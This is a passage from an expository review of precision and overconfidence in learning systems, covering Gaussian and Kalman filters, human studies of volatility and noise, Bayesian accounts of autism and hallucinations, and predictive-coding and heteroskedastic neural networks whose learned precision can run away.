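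The hierarchical Gaussian filter is designed to learn volatility, so the agent does correct its mistake, but the filter's equations make this very slow here. The average volatility error is only about 0.005, and the filter multiplies it by the share of the forecast's variance that comes from volatility, which is about 1% because the agent's volatility estimate is so low. If *κ* and the higher level's precision were both 1, the first 1% rise in the estimate would take about 400 readings. While the higher level is learning so little, its own uncertainty grows and speeds up the correction, but only if its steps have a variance above zero.

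An agent that directly compared how probable each value of *q* made its readings would typically favour the right value by hundreds to one after about thirty readings. The filter is slower because it updates its beliefs one step at a time, using approximations that need little computation. Other methods of learning volatility may behave differently. For example, Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, give up some of the filter's flexibility to approximate exact inference more closely.

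So a learning agent's precision may exceed the limit that a changing world puts on a calibrated agent's. Whether it does depends on how the agent learns and what it first believed about volatility.

### Mistaking change for noise

An agent may have to estimate both the volatility of the temperature and the noise in its thermometer. This is difficult because both make the readings vary more, but the agent needs a larger gain when volatility is higher and a smaller one when noise is higher.

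An agent can use the order of its readings to tell drift from noise. Drift in the temperature makes successive readings more correlated, and noise makes them less so. Piray and Daw built a model that learns volatility and noise together from these patterns. They tested it on simulated series with a volatility of 0.5 or 1.5 and a noise variance of 1 or 3. An ideal agent that knew these values would settle on a gain of 0.5 both when the two were low and when they were high. Its posterior precision would be 2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so an observer could not infer the precision from the gain alone.

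Piray and Daw then disabled parts of their model. When it couldn't learn about noise, it treated noise as change, so it learned faster from noisier outcomes, although it should have learned more slowly. When it couldn't learn about volatility, it treated change as noise and learned more slowly when the world was changing faster.

The second mistake can push an agent's precision far above the level that its world justifies. For example, an agent may be certain that a room's temperature is constant but learn how noisy its thermometer is. Suppose the temperature really drifts with a *q* of 0.01, and the thermometer's noise has a variance of 1. As the temperature wanders away from the average of past readings, the agent's errors grow. It wrongly attributes them to the thermometer and lowers the precision it assigns to the readings. After a thousand readings, it will typically estimate the noise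 variance at about 2.7 and give its belief about the temperature a precision of about 375. That precision implies a typical error of about 0.05 degrees, but the actual typical error is about 1.8 degrees. With more readings, the precision of its belief levels off at around 600, six times the ceiling on a calibrated agent's forecasts, while its errors keep growing.

Experiments suggest that animals can distinguish change from noise to some extent. In one experiment that Piray and Daw describe, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock, and some of them then heard the tone a few times without the shock. When the shock was later made stronger, those rats learned about the change faster than the others. In other experiments, animals that had been rewarded after a cue only some of the time took longer to stop expecting the reward once it ended. Piray and Daw's model reproduces both results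 because it treats a sudden break in a reliable pattern as a sign of change and steady unreliability as noise.

Rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a region involved in learning about rewards and threats, learned more slowly after a change that made healthy rats learn faster. The model predicts this for an animal that mistakes change for noise, but the result doesn't prove that the rats' brains use the same calculation.

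### Do people adjust to volatility?

The best-known human experiment is in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007). Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a changeable phase of 170 trials, the better colour was correct 80% of the time and switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the changeable phase first. The points at stake for each colour also varied, so the less likely colour was sometimes the better bet.

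Behrens and colleagues estimated each person's learning rate, which corresponds to the gain, in the later part of each phase. The rate was higher when the better colour kept switching (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005). That p-value fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.01. On average, people's learning rates were within one standard error of those of an ideal Bayesian learner that estimated volatility as it went along.

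The Bayesian learner also predicted people's choices better than the alternatives, even though its learning rate was not fitted to each person. Behrens and colleagues found that on difficult trials, where the two options were worth nearly the same, it predicted 76% of choices. A model with one fitted learning rate per person predicted 69%, and a model with a separate rate for each phase predicted 73%.

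In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner. When they saw the outcome of each choice, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, rose with estimated volatility. People in whom this increase was larger also tended to have higher learning rates.

These results suggest that people lower their confidence in old information when the world becomes less stable, but can't show whether people distinguish volatility from noise. An outcome that can only be right or wrong has no separate noise level to adjust, because its variance depends entirely on how often it is right.

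Later studies mostly support the effect of volatility. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, participants played slot machines in two imaginary casinos, one stable and one volatile. They used higher learning rates in the volatile casino, even though each trial was randomly set in one or the other. But one analysis in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* found no sign of a volatility effect (p = 0.919), possibly because the design, taken from Behrens and colleagues, has more volatile trials than stable ones.

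McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, varied noise and volatility separately, first with 80 people and then with 160. Volatility raised the rate at which people learned from bad outcomes in both experiments, and from good outcomes in the first, but only when noise was low. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning studied 70 people and also found that greater volatility raised learning rates, while greater noise had no consistent effect. When volatility was low, noise raised the learning rate, although it should lower it.

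Pulcu and Browning tried to reproduce this by impairing an ideal Bayesian learner in different ways. A learner that couldn't follow changes in noise didn't match people's behaviour, and neither did one that couldn't follow changes in volatility. A learner with only a coarse estimate of each, at the extreme just "high" or "low", matched much better. On this account, people do try to adjust to noise but often mistake it for change. That mistake makes an agent less precise than it could be, so it wouldn't count against a limit on precision.

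People do better in a task where they catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movement provides the volatility and the wind provides the noise. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) gave this task to 2,532 people online. On average, learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise, and both effects were very clear. Two earlier experiments in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans* (2024) found the same. The story may help because participants learn from it that there are two separate causes to look for. This knowledge would help an artificial agent too, and a designer could build it in.

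The averages hide large differences between people. Fang and Piray classed 526 participants as responding correctly to both volatility and noise. Another 349 learned faster when there was more noise, and 315 learned more slowly when there was more volatility, as if they mistook change for noise. The rest fitted none of these groups. Each person did only four blocks of trials, so some may have been put in the wrong group by chance, although Fang and Piray set strict criteria to reduce this. Even so, about one person in eight seemed to mistake change for noise, the kind of error that made an agent in the drifting room far more precise than it should have been.

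## What does too much precision cost?

In the drifting room, an agent that mistook change for noise gave its belief a precision of 375 when its typical error was 1.8 degrees. The harm depends on how the agent uses the belief. For some purposes it needs only a best estimate, but for others it also needs to know how wrong that estimate might be. Suppose a robot keeps three standard deviations away from walls, and its typical position error is 10 centimetres. If the precision of its position estimate is a hundred times too high, it will leave 3 centimetres of clearance instead of 30.

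### The cost to forecasts

A common score for forecasts is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, probability density replaces probability. Lower scores are better. The unit is the nat, and each extra nat means the probability assigned to the outcome was lower by a factor of about 2.7.

Suppose a bell-shaped forecast has the right centre, but its precision is *R* times the correct value. Its expected log loss is then higher than a calibrated forecast's by

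½(*R* − 1 − ln *R*)

| Precision relative to the correct value, *R* | Extra log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 496 |

Too much precision lowers a forecast's score far more than too little. Narrowing a forecast raises its peak, which improves the score by ½ ln *R*. But the same errors now lie more standard deviations from the centre, and the penalty for them grows in proportion to *R*. At *R* = 100, the higher peak adds 2.3 nats to the score, while the increased penalty subtracts 49.5. A forecast that is too vague loses score because its peak is too low, but that loss grows only logarithmically.

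An agent that is unsure of the correct precision should therefore choose a low value. If the true precision is equally likely to be 1 or 100, the best single value to use is about 2.

The agent can do better still by averaging its forecast over all the precisions it considers possible. Suppose the true precision is 1, and the agent has a broad gamma hyperprior with mean 100 (a shape of 1 and a rate of 0.01). Averaging gives its forecast much thicker tails than a bell curve. Its first forecast then incurs about 1.8 extra nats of loss, compared with 47 if the agent were certain that the precision was 100.

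Any finite excess of precision adds a finite amount to the expected log loss, and a small excess adds very little. A precision 10% too high adds about 0.002 nats. The expected loss is infinite only for an infinitely precise forecast, which allows for no error at all. Expected log loss is therefore lowest at *R* = 1, but it sets no upper limit on precision.

The size of the penalty also depends on how the agent is scored. The agent whose programmer set its thermometer's precision to 100 instead of 1 had a squared error only about a quarter higher than it should have been, but its log loss was about 47 nats higher. If the agent reports only its best estimate, squared error is the relevant score, and a designer might not notice that anything is wrong.

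### The cost of relearning

Suppose an agent believes that a room's temperature never changes, and it has taken 10,000 readings at around 20 °C. The heating then comes on and keeps the room at 23 °C. The agent's estimate is the average of all its readings, so it needs about 10,000 new readings to get halfway to 23 °C and about 90,000 to get nine tenths of the way.

An agent with a constant gain of 0.095, the best value for the drifting room, closes 9.5% of the remaining gap with each reading. It closes half of the original gap in about seven readings and nine tenths in about 23.

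Until the heating came on, the slower agent was more accurate. Its squared error had fallen to about 0.0001, while the faster agent's stayed at about 0.05 because it kept responding to noise. Over 20,000 readings, with the three-degree change in the middle, the slower agent's squared errors added up to about 45,000 and the faster agent's to about 1,040. But if the temperature had changed by less than about 0.44 degrees, the slower agent would have had the lower total, even though it treats the temperature as fixed.

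The slow agent takes so long because it has ruled out change, not simply because its belief is precise.

An agent can be slow to relearn for reasons other than overprecision. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, argue that people resist changing their beliefs partly because doing so takes mental effort and can mean losing status or friends. In their model, an agent weighs how useful a new belief would be against how far it would have to move from the old one. Simple versions of the model reproduce confirmation bias and the tendency of opposing groups to grow further apart. An agent like this might keep an outdated belief that it doesn't hold very confidently, because changing it isn't worth the trouble.

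### Ignoring evidence and chasing noise

An agent whose prior beliefs are too precise has too low a gain, so it ignores good evidence. Too much sensory precision has the opposite effect, making the gain so high that the agent responds to noise.

The table shows both mistakes in the drifting room, where the true volatility is 0.01 and the thermometer's true precision is 1. "Actual precision" is one divided by the agent's mean squared error.

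| Agent's mistake | Gain | Stated precision | Actual precision | Readings to get halfway after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7 |
| Volatility 100 times too low | 0.010 | 100 | 2.0 | 69 |
| Sensory precision 100 times too high | 0.62 | 162 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Both | 0.095 | 1,051 | 10.5 | 7 |

Both mistakes raise the agent's squared error to about five times what it could be. An agent that ignores evidence lags behind the temperature, so its successive prediction errors tend to have the same sign, while an agent that chases noise overshoots, so its errors tend to alternate in sign. A learning agent could use this difference to tell which mistake it was making.

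When the agent makes both mistakes at once, their effects on the gain cancel out, so its estimates are as good as they can be. But the precision it states is a hundred times too high. This error would show up only in something that used the stated precision, such as the robot's rule about walls.

### When a Kalman filter diverges

Engineers say a tracking system diverges when it gives its own estimates so much precision that it can no longer correct them. The standard Kalman filter is vulnerable because it calculates its variance entirely from the volatility and noise that its designer assumed. The readings don't affect that calculation, so even large errors don't lower the filter's stated precision.

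Suppose the filter's designer assumes that a room's temperature is constant, but the room warms by a thousandth of a degree between readings. After 10,000 readings the room is 10 degrees warmer. The filter has averaged all the readings, so its estimate is 5 degrees too low, while its stated typical error is a hundredth of a degree. Its gain has fallen to 0.0001, which means each new reading moves the estimate by only a ten-thousandth of the difference between them. A system that tracks a spacecraft can fail in the same way if its model leaves out a small force.

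The usual remedy is to add process noise, which means assuming that the hidden state is more volatile than the model implies. With an added variance of 0.01 per reading, the gain never falls below about 0.095, and the estimate lags behind the warming room by only about a hundredth of a degree. The extra noise stands in for whatever the model has left out, even though the engineer knows that the room isn't changing at random.

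Another remedy is covariance inflation, which multiplies the filter's variance by a number slightly above one at each step. Weather forecasters use it because they estimate variance from a limited number of simulated weather patterns, which tends to make the estimate too small.

Both remedies limit precision, and the limit depends on a number the engineer chooses. Adding a variance of 0.01 at each step keeps the precision of the next forecast below 100, however good the sensor is. Inflating the variance by 10% divides the precision by 1.1 before each reading adds to it, so the precision of the belief levels off at 11 times the sensor's, and a better sensor raises that limit.

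The added noise that provides this protection would make the filter less accurate if the room's temperature really were constant. After 10,000 readings, its typical error would still be about 0.22 degrees, instead of 0.01. Neither remedy can correct a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high.

Engineers can also check whether a filter is overconfident by multiplying each squared prediction error by the precision the filter assigned to that forecast. The results should average about 1. If they average 10, the forecasts are ten times too precise, and the engineer or the filter itself can increase the variance, which lowers the precision.

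### Do autistic people give errors too much weight?

Psychologists have used similar ideas to explain autism and hallucinations. Their experiments can reveal drawbacks of too much precision, but they weren't designed to find a limit. To find one, researchers would need to make a signal more and more reliable and see whether people's confidence in it stopped rising. Most of these studies instead compare how much weight different groups give to new evidence, which doesn't show how high the precisions themselves are.

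Van de Cruys, Evers and colleagues proposed in *Precise Minds in Uncertain Worlds* (2014) that autism involves "high, inflexible precision of prediction errors". Everyone has to learn which errors to ignore. If a quantity normally varies by three units either way, an error of two units shouldn't change the prediction. On this theory, autistic people give such errors too much weight whatever the context, so they learn from chance variations that won't recur. Van de Cruys and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a neural network learns its training examples so exactly that it does badly on new ones.

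The theory predicts that learning every detail helps when a task requires exact matches, and Van de Cruys and colleagues cite studies in which autistic people were unusually good at rote learning and at finding a target among similar shapes. It also predicts difficulty when people have to generalise or decide for themselves what matters, especially in social situations. Van de Cruys and colleagues interpret repetitive behaviour as a way to find some predictability in a world that seems full of errors. Their paper uses earlier findings to support the theory but doesn't test it.

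A rival theory attributes the extra weight on the senses to weak prior beliefs. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* illustrates it with the hollow-mask illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face because people expect faces to bulge outwards. Someone with a weaker expectation might see the mask as it is. Nearly all faces do bulge outwards, and even a well-calibrated belief is sometimes wrong, so the illusion doesn't mean that most people's expectation is overprecise.

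Lawson, Mathys and Rees (2017), in *Adults with autism overestimate the volatility of the sensory environment*, proposed a different explanation. They tested 49 adults, with and without autism, who had to decide whether each picture showed a face or a house. A high or low tone before each picture hinted at the answer, but what each tone predicted changed during the experiment. Unexpected pictures surprised the autistic adults less, judging by their reactions and the size of their pupils. Those who were less surprised tended to have more severe symptoms. Results from a model based on the hierarchical Gaussian filter suggested that the autistic adults learned too much about how changeable the task was and too little from individual surprises.

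These accounts conflict, although in both of them autistic people overestimate change. If every error gets too much weight, individual surprises should produce more learning, but Lawson and colleagues found that they produced less. In their model, overestimating volatility also makes forecasts less precise, so their result is evidence of too little precision in forecasts and can't show what happens when forecasts are too precise.

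Later studies haven't settled the matter. In *Predicting emotional valence in autism*, Plank, Pior and colleagues (2026) repeated the tone experiment with happy and fearful faces, using the same kind of model and hypotheses registered in advance. They tested 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults and found no credible difference between the groups in background expectations of change, or in how unexpected faces affected reaction times or pupils. They found a 92.5% probability that sudden changes affected the autistic adults' responses more, just below their 95% threshold. The groups may have been too small to reveal a subtle difference, and by the end of the task the tones no longer detectably affected participants' reaction times.

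*Children on the autism spectrum update their behaviour* tested the idea of uniformly high weights more directly, using a task like that of Behrens and colleagues. Autistic children did not generally have higher learning rates than other children, and they adjusted their rates when rewards became more changeable.

Results from movement tasks also disagree. *An examination of active inference in autistic adults using immersive virtual reality* found that autistic adults moved their eyes and arms as if their surroundings were unstable, which fits Lawson and colleagues' account. But *Testing predictive coding theories of autism spectrum disorder*, a 2023 study of object lifting and anticipatory eye movements, found no sign that autistic people saw the world as persistently volatile. The autistic participants had more trouble adjusting their learning rates when conditions changed, which would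 mean their precision was inflexible but not necessarily high.

In some experiments, autistic people learn too slowly after a change instead of too fast. *Prediction learning in adults with autism and its molecular correlates* found that autistic adults could reverse a learned prediction when a cue was right 75% of the time. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the cue was right only 62.5% of the time, and autistic adults learned the first prediction but didn't revise it after the change.

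Shi, Allenmark and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Processing in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They asked 32 autistic and 32 non-autistic people to reproduce how long a yellow disk stayed on a screen, and fitted a model with two gains. One gain determined how much each person's estimate depended on the disk they had just seen, and the other determined how much that disk changed their expectations for later trials. The autistic participants changed their expectations more after each disk. At first this made them rely less on what they had learned, but by the end of a session they relied on it about as much as the non-autistic participants did. Whether an experiment finds a difference could therefore depend on how long it lasts.

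Research in mice suggests how a brain might fail to reduce its response to predictable events. *Atypical cortical feedback underlies failure to process contextual information* (Ferrarese and Asari, 2025) compared ordinary mice with mice that had only one working copy of *Scn2a*, a gene associated with autism. The mice saw striped patterns, one of which usually came before a threatening dark shape. Once this sequence had become predictable, neurons in a visual area of the midbrain responded less to the shape in ordinary mice, but not in the others. Suppressing signals from the visual cortex to this area removed the reduction in ordinary mice. This suggests that adapting to predictable events depends on feedback from the cortex, but mice with one altered gene may not resemble most autistic people.

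The human evidence is weak overall. *10 years of Bayesian theories of autism* (Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès, 2023) reviewed the studies and found highly mixed results. A slight majority of the studies reported no difference in how autistic people combined prior beliefs with new evidence. Many studies were too small, and their methods were often inconsistent. Differences appeared more often when people had to form their expectations during the experiment, which fits Shi and colleagues' view that the difference lies in learning.

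Research on anxiety shows more clearly how misjudging volatility can hurt performance. In *Anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex oscillations underlie learning alterations* (Hein, Gong and colleagues, 2023), 19 people with high anxiety and 20 with low anxiety chose between two images for small rewards. The anxious participants overestimated volatility. They switched images on 24% of trials, compared with 16% for the others, mostly because they switched more often after a loss. They won less often in the first half of the task but had caught up by the second. Like the autistic adults in Lawson and colleagues' study, they seem to have had too little confidence in their forecasts, so their poorer early results show the harm of a high gain more than that of high precision.

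### Hallucinations and strong expectations

Hallucinations provide better evidence about overprecise beliefs. If someone's expectation of a sound is strong enough, they may hear it in silence. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) tested this in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* by repeatedly playing a faint tone while showing people a checkerboard. Over 360 trials, the researchers made the tone quieter or left it out more often. They counted a conditioned hallucination whenever someone reported a tone that hadn't been played.

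The 59 participants belonged to four groups: people with a psychotic illness who heard voices, people with a psychotic illness who didn't, people with no diagnosed illness who heard voices every day, and people with no diagnosed illness who didn't hear voices. All four groups sometimes reported tones that weren't there, but the people who heard voices did so more often, whether or not they were ill (F(1,55) = 19.59, p < 0.0001). They were also more confident about those reports. Brain regions that respond to tones were more active when participants wrongly reported a tone than when they correctly reported silence, which suggests that they were hearing something rather than guessing.

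Powers and colleagues then estimated how much weight each person gave to expectations relative to sensory evidence. A value of 1 meant equal weight, and higher values meant more weight on expectations. People who heard voices had higher values, again whether or not they had a diagnosed illness (F(1,55) = 13.96, p < 0.001).

The two groups with psychotic illness were also slower to recognise the change as the tone accompanied the checkerboard less reliably (p = 0.018). This resembles the behaviour of the agent that treated a drifting room as constant. Powers and colleagues suggest that it could reflect a strong belief that such relationships are fixed, or a weak belief about how often they change. They add that resisting change may be sensible for someone whose expectations are constantly violated.

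A high relative weight on expectations can come from unusually precise expectations or, as *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* points out, from giving too little precision to the senses. *Hallucinations both in and out of context* describes simulations in which artificial agents hallucinated when strong expectations were combined with low sensory precision, because they couldn't use silence to correct themselves. An agent with equally strong expectations and better use of its senses might not hallucinate.

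Several later studies support the link with expectations. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reports that people at high risk of psychosis also have more conditioned hallucinations. *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2026 review, finds a similar reliance on expectations in several disorders. This reliance seems to vary with the severity of symptoms, so it may come and go with the illness. But direct comparisons between people with schizophrenia and healthy people are less consistent, and according to *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved*, some find that patients rely too little on expectations.

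One reason may be that expectations come from different sources. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) distinguishes expectations that people bring to an experiment from those that the experimenter gives them. A person could be very ready to hear speech in noise but pay little attention to a hint about the next word. The choice of sound might matter too. Jacquet, Dondé and Bortolon (2025), in *Does negative voice content enhance strong priors and conditioned hallucinations?*, note that the standard experiment uses tones, while most patients describe hearing words, often unpleasant ones.

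People with schizophrenia can also give too much weight to useless signals. In *Modeling subjective relevance in schizophrenia and its relation to aberrant salience*, Katthagen, Mathys and colleagues (2018) showed coloured or grey shapes to 42 people with schizophrenia and 42 healthy people. At any time, either the colour or the shape predicted whether a coin would appear, and the other feature was irrelevant. The researchers measured how differently people responded to the two versions of the irrelevant feature, such as squares and triangles when only colour mattered. This difference was larger in the patients. Strong expectations and undue attention to irrelevant signals could coexist if they affect different levels of the brain's model, but then schizophrenia could not be described as a single "precision" being too high.

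Some researchers doubt that strong expectations explain hallucinations at all. In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (2025), a strong expectation means slow learning from new evidence. Simulated observers that learned slowly did not meet the paper's criteria for a good model of hallucinations. Observers that instead began with a bias towards hearing a signal would lose that bias if they learned normally, which doesn't match how patients behave.

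*Episodic Visual Hallucinations, Inference and Free Energy* points out that even people prone to visual hallucinations see the world correctly most of the time. Most explanations of the hallucinations rely on constant conditions, such as poor eyesight or a lasting imbalance between expectations and the senses. If the imbalance is constant, something else must determine when a hallucination begins and ends.

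## What happens when artificial networks learn their own precision?

Most artificial networks that use predictive coding can't become overprecise, because their designers fix every precision at one. In these networks, each layer predicts the activity of the next. The network adjusts its activity to reduce the prediction errors, then changes its connection weights to predict better next time. In *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) report that the large majority of predictive coding networks for machine learning keep precision at one throughout training. A network described in *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (2026) still adds up squared errors without weighting them. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) vary precision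 during training, but with a rule they wrote by hand.

A network that learns its own precision needs a different objective. For each prediction error *e* with precision π, it minimises

½π*e*² − ½ ln π

The first term penalizes errors more as precision rises, while the second rewards high precision. The two terms balance when the precision π equals 1/*e*², where *e* is the typical error, so if the typical error is a tenth of a unit, the best precision is 100. In *Precision estimation and second-order errors in cortical circuits*, Granier, Petrovici and colleagues (2023) use this objective in a model of the cerebral cortex. Each area in the model predicts the activity of the area below it and how precise that prediction will be, which can depend on context.

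Learning precision works well when the inputs are actually noisy. In *Predictive Coding, Precision and Natural Gradients*, Ofner, Ratul and colleagues (2021) gave a network inputs with a noise variance of 10, and it learned a variance of about 10. But if the error is exactly zero, the first term of the objective is zero at any precision, and the objective keeps improving as π rises.

### Runaway precision between layers

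In a network with several layers, some precisions can grow without limit even while the network's answer is wrong. In *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) analyse a simple linear network that has made an error on one item. While its weights stay fixed, the network can spread the error across its layers in different ways. It alternates between adjusting its activity to suit the current precisions and setting each layer's precision to the number of units in the layer divided by the layer's total squared error.

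A layer with a smaller error gets a higher precision. On the next round, the network therefore shifts more of the error into its less precise layers, which makes the precise layer's error smaller still. Suppose two layers of the same width start with equal precisions, but one has 1.5 times the squared error of the other. In the case that Bindra and Panwar solve exactly, the layer with less error will be 1.5 times as precise as the other after one round, 17 times after three, and about 288,000 times after five. Eventually the less precise layer holds nearly all the error and its precision stays finite, while the other layer's precision grows without limit.

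Bindra and Panwar show that a gamma hyperprior keeps the precisions finite and makes the division of error between layers less extreme. Without one, the network's activity depends only on the ratios between precisions, so multiplying them all by the same number would leave that activity unchanged.

A large difference in precision between layers can also be useful. Bindra and Panwar trained networks to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then taught them to give the same five labels to the digits 5 to 9. With equal precisions, this typically lowered accuracy on the old digits by 22.3 percentage points. When they multiplied the precision of every layer except the first by 500, nearly all the learning took place in the first layer, and accuracy on the old digits fell by only 0.45 points. But these networks recognised only 43% of new examples of the digits 5 to 9, compared with 59% for networks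 in which every layer learned by backpropagation, the usual method. Allowing only the first layer to learn preserved accuracy on the old digits about as well, so the difference in precision helped mainly by controlling where learning happened.

### A network of Gaussian filters

Baskakovs and colleagues built a network out of hierarchical Gaussian filters, the method that tracked the room's drifting temperature. Each unit has a belief about its own state, with a mean and a precision. The image goes in at the top and the correct label at the bottom. Predictions travel down through the layers, while errors and precisions travel up. Each unit updates its belief in one step, whereas the standard predictive coding network they compared it with took 20 steps.

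The weights change afterwards, in proportion to the prediction error, the activity of the unit making the prediction, and a precision. High precision speeds up learning here because it is the precision of a unit's activity. When an agent is instead very sure of the quantity it is learning, as in the constant room, it learns more slowly.

Each unit can also have a volatility parent, a higher-level belief that lowers the unit's precision after large errors and raises it after small ones, as in the drifting room. Without volatility parents, a unit's precision still changes as evidence accumulates, but the size of its errors doesn't affect it. The precision settles at a level that depends on the network's structure.

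Baskakovs and colleagues switched volatility learning off in their main experiments, which used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and shoes. With eight hidden layers of 32 units, their network classified 86.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 59.3% for the standard predictive coding network and 87.4% for a network trained by backpropagation. With two hidden layers, their network was slightly better than both. These results support its method of passing beliefs between layers, but the experiments did not test whether a network benefits from learning precision from its errors.

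They also tested how well the network adapts when the world changes. After training it on 6,000 images, they ran it for 3,000 more iterations, shuffling the labels of five of the ten classes every 64 iterations and leaving the other five unchanged. They didn't reset the network's precisions after a shuffle, so it had to adapt starting from the precisions it had already learned. Over about 47 shuffles, it recovered faster than both the standard predictive coding network and the one trained by backpropagation, and it had lower error between shuffles.

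This shows that accumulated precision needn't stop a network from adapting. But Baskakovs and colleagues don't report turning volatility learning on for this test. If it was off, the network can't have recovered by lowering its precision in response to larger errors.

### What happened when precision could respond to errors

They did turn on volatility learning for a smaller problem, classifying points on a four-armed spiral. They compared networks that learned precision with networks that kept it fixed, at depths of 6 and 16 layers, with 12 units in every layer. They trained each design from ten random starting points, for 50 passes through the data each time.

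At depth 6, both designs solved the problem in fewer than 20 passes, though the fixed-precision networks did somewhat better. They also did better at depth 16. Baskakovs and colleagues tracked the precisions inside the 16-layer networks and found that learned precisions rose by several orders of magnitude. The increase differed from layer to layer, so the gap between layers kept growing. In the fixed-precision networks, precision stayed stable and about the same in every layer.

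Learning precision did have one of its intended effects, which was to make the precision-weighted errors more stable. It didn't make the changes in the weights more stable. Baskakovs and colleagues suspect the growing gap between layers. They had tried to prevent this kind of problem by multiplying each weight change by a fraction:

lower layer's precision ÷ (lower layer's precision + upper layer's precision)

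Like the gain, this fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a very high precision can't make the weight changes explode. But if the upper layer is a thousand times as precise as the lower one, the fraction is about 0.001, and the weights between them hardly change. If the reverse is true, the fraction is close to 1. A large gap in precision can leave some layers learning far more slowly than others, so the formula only partly solved the problem.

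Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to directly testing what happens when a deep predictive network sets its own precision. Precision rose a great deal and accuracy suffered. But the networks were tiny, the task was artificial, and 50 passes are too few to show whether precision would have levelled off later. Baskakovs and colleagues report precisions only for the deeper networks, so the experiment can't show whether precision rises further as networks get larger.

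### A cap that can move

Baskakovs and colleagues fixed each unit's volatility at *e*⁻¹⁰ (about 0.000045) in their main experiments. This keeps predictive precision below one divided by the volatility, or *e*¹⁰ (about 22,000). The drifting room had the same kind of limit, but here the researchers chose the volatility.

With a volatility parent, the exponent becomes μ − 10, where μ is the parent's current estimate, and the cap becomes *e*^(10 − μ). The cap is about 3.3 million when μ is −5 and about 148 when μ is 5. Errors smaller than predicted push μ down, and μ has no lower bound in the formula, so the cap can rise indefinitely if such errors continue.

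The cap also applies only to forecasts. When evidence arrives, a unit's precision increases by the precision of each unit it predicts, multiplied by the square of the weight between them. Large weights can therefore raise its posterior precision above 22,000.

The units that represent labels have no such cap. If the network gives a label a probability of *p*, Baskakovs and colleagues define the precision of that prediction as 1 ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)). That is 4 when the network is completely unsure, about 101 when it is 99% sure, and about 10,000 when it is 99.99% sure. This precision grows without limit as the network approaches certainty, whereas entropy, the other measure of uncertainty for categories, falls only to zero.

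### Variance collapse

Ordinary neural networks can also learn precision. An engineer gives the network two outputs, one for its best estimate and one for the variance around it, and trains both with the objective from the start of this section. In a large network, this can lead to variance collapse. The network fits its training data exactly, noise included, so its errors on those data fall to zero. It can then improve its score by ½ ln π for every data point just by raising its precision.

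Raising the precision from 1 to 10,000 improves the score by 4.6 nats per data point, and every further tenfold increase adds another 1.15. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the pressure to reduce the variance grows as the variance shrinks, so the collapse speeds up.

The forecasts in the previous section incurred a penalty for overprecision because the agent faced real errors. In variance collapse, the penalty doesn't appear until the network is given new data. If the true noise variance is 1, a precision of 10,000 adds about 5,000 nats to the expected loss on each new observation, even when the best estimate is right. Training doesn't include that loss, so it can't correct the precision.

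In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) show that if a network is sufficiently flexible, fitting a single data point exactly is enough to let the precision at that point grow without limit. Making the best estimate smoother doesn't reliably prevent this, because even a very smooth curve may pass exactly through a data point. Wong-Toi and colleagues therefore recommend penalising complexity in the precision as well as in the best estimate.

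If the penalty on the best estimate is too strong relative to the other penalty, the network predicts nearly the same value everywhere and treats all remaining variation as noise. If it is too weak, the network fits the noise and its predicted variance collapses. Wong-Toi and colleagues found that networks could switch abruptly between these two failures when the penalties were weak. Some intermediate settings let both outputs fit the data reasonably well, but an engineer has to search for them.

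Variance collapse depends on the network measuring its errors on data it has already learned from. The agent in the drifting room forecast each reading before seeing it, so its error could be zero only by luck. A predictive agent that learns from each observation only once has some protection, but it loses that protection if it trains repeatedly on stored observations and treats its shrinking errors as evidence that the world is less noisy.

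### Who sets the limit?

The simplest remedy is a variance floor, the lower limit on variance described earlier. If errors are zero, the objective keeps improving until precision reaches the maximum the floor allows, so the learned precision reflects the engineer's choice of floor much more than the data. Some networks learn the logarithm of precision instead, as Baioumy and colleagues' robot arm did. This keeps precision positive but sets no upper limit.

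A hyperprior on precision works more gradually. How tightly it limits precision depends on how many data points share the same value. With the gamma hyperprior from the earlier example (*a* = *b* = 1), a precision shared by a million exactly fitted points can reach 500,001. If every point has its own precision, an exact fit can raise each one only to 1.5, however many points there are. A neural network falls between these cases because it gives similar inputs similar precisions. The designer chooses both the strength of the hyperprior and how data points share precisions.

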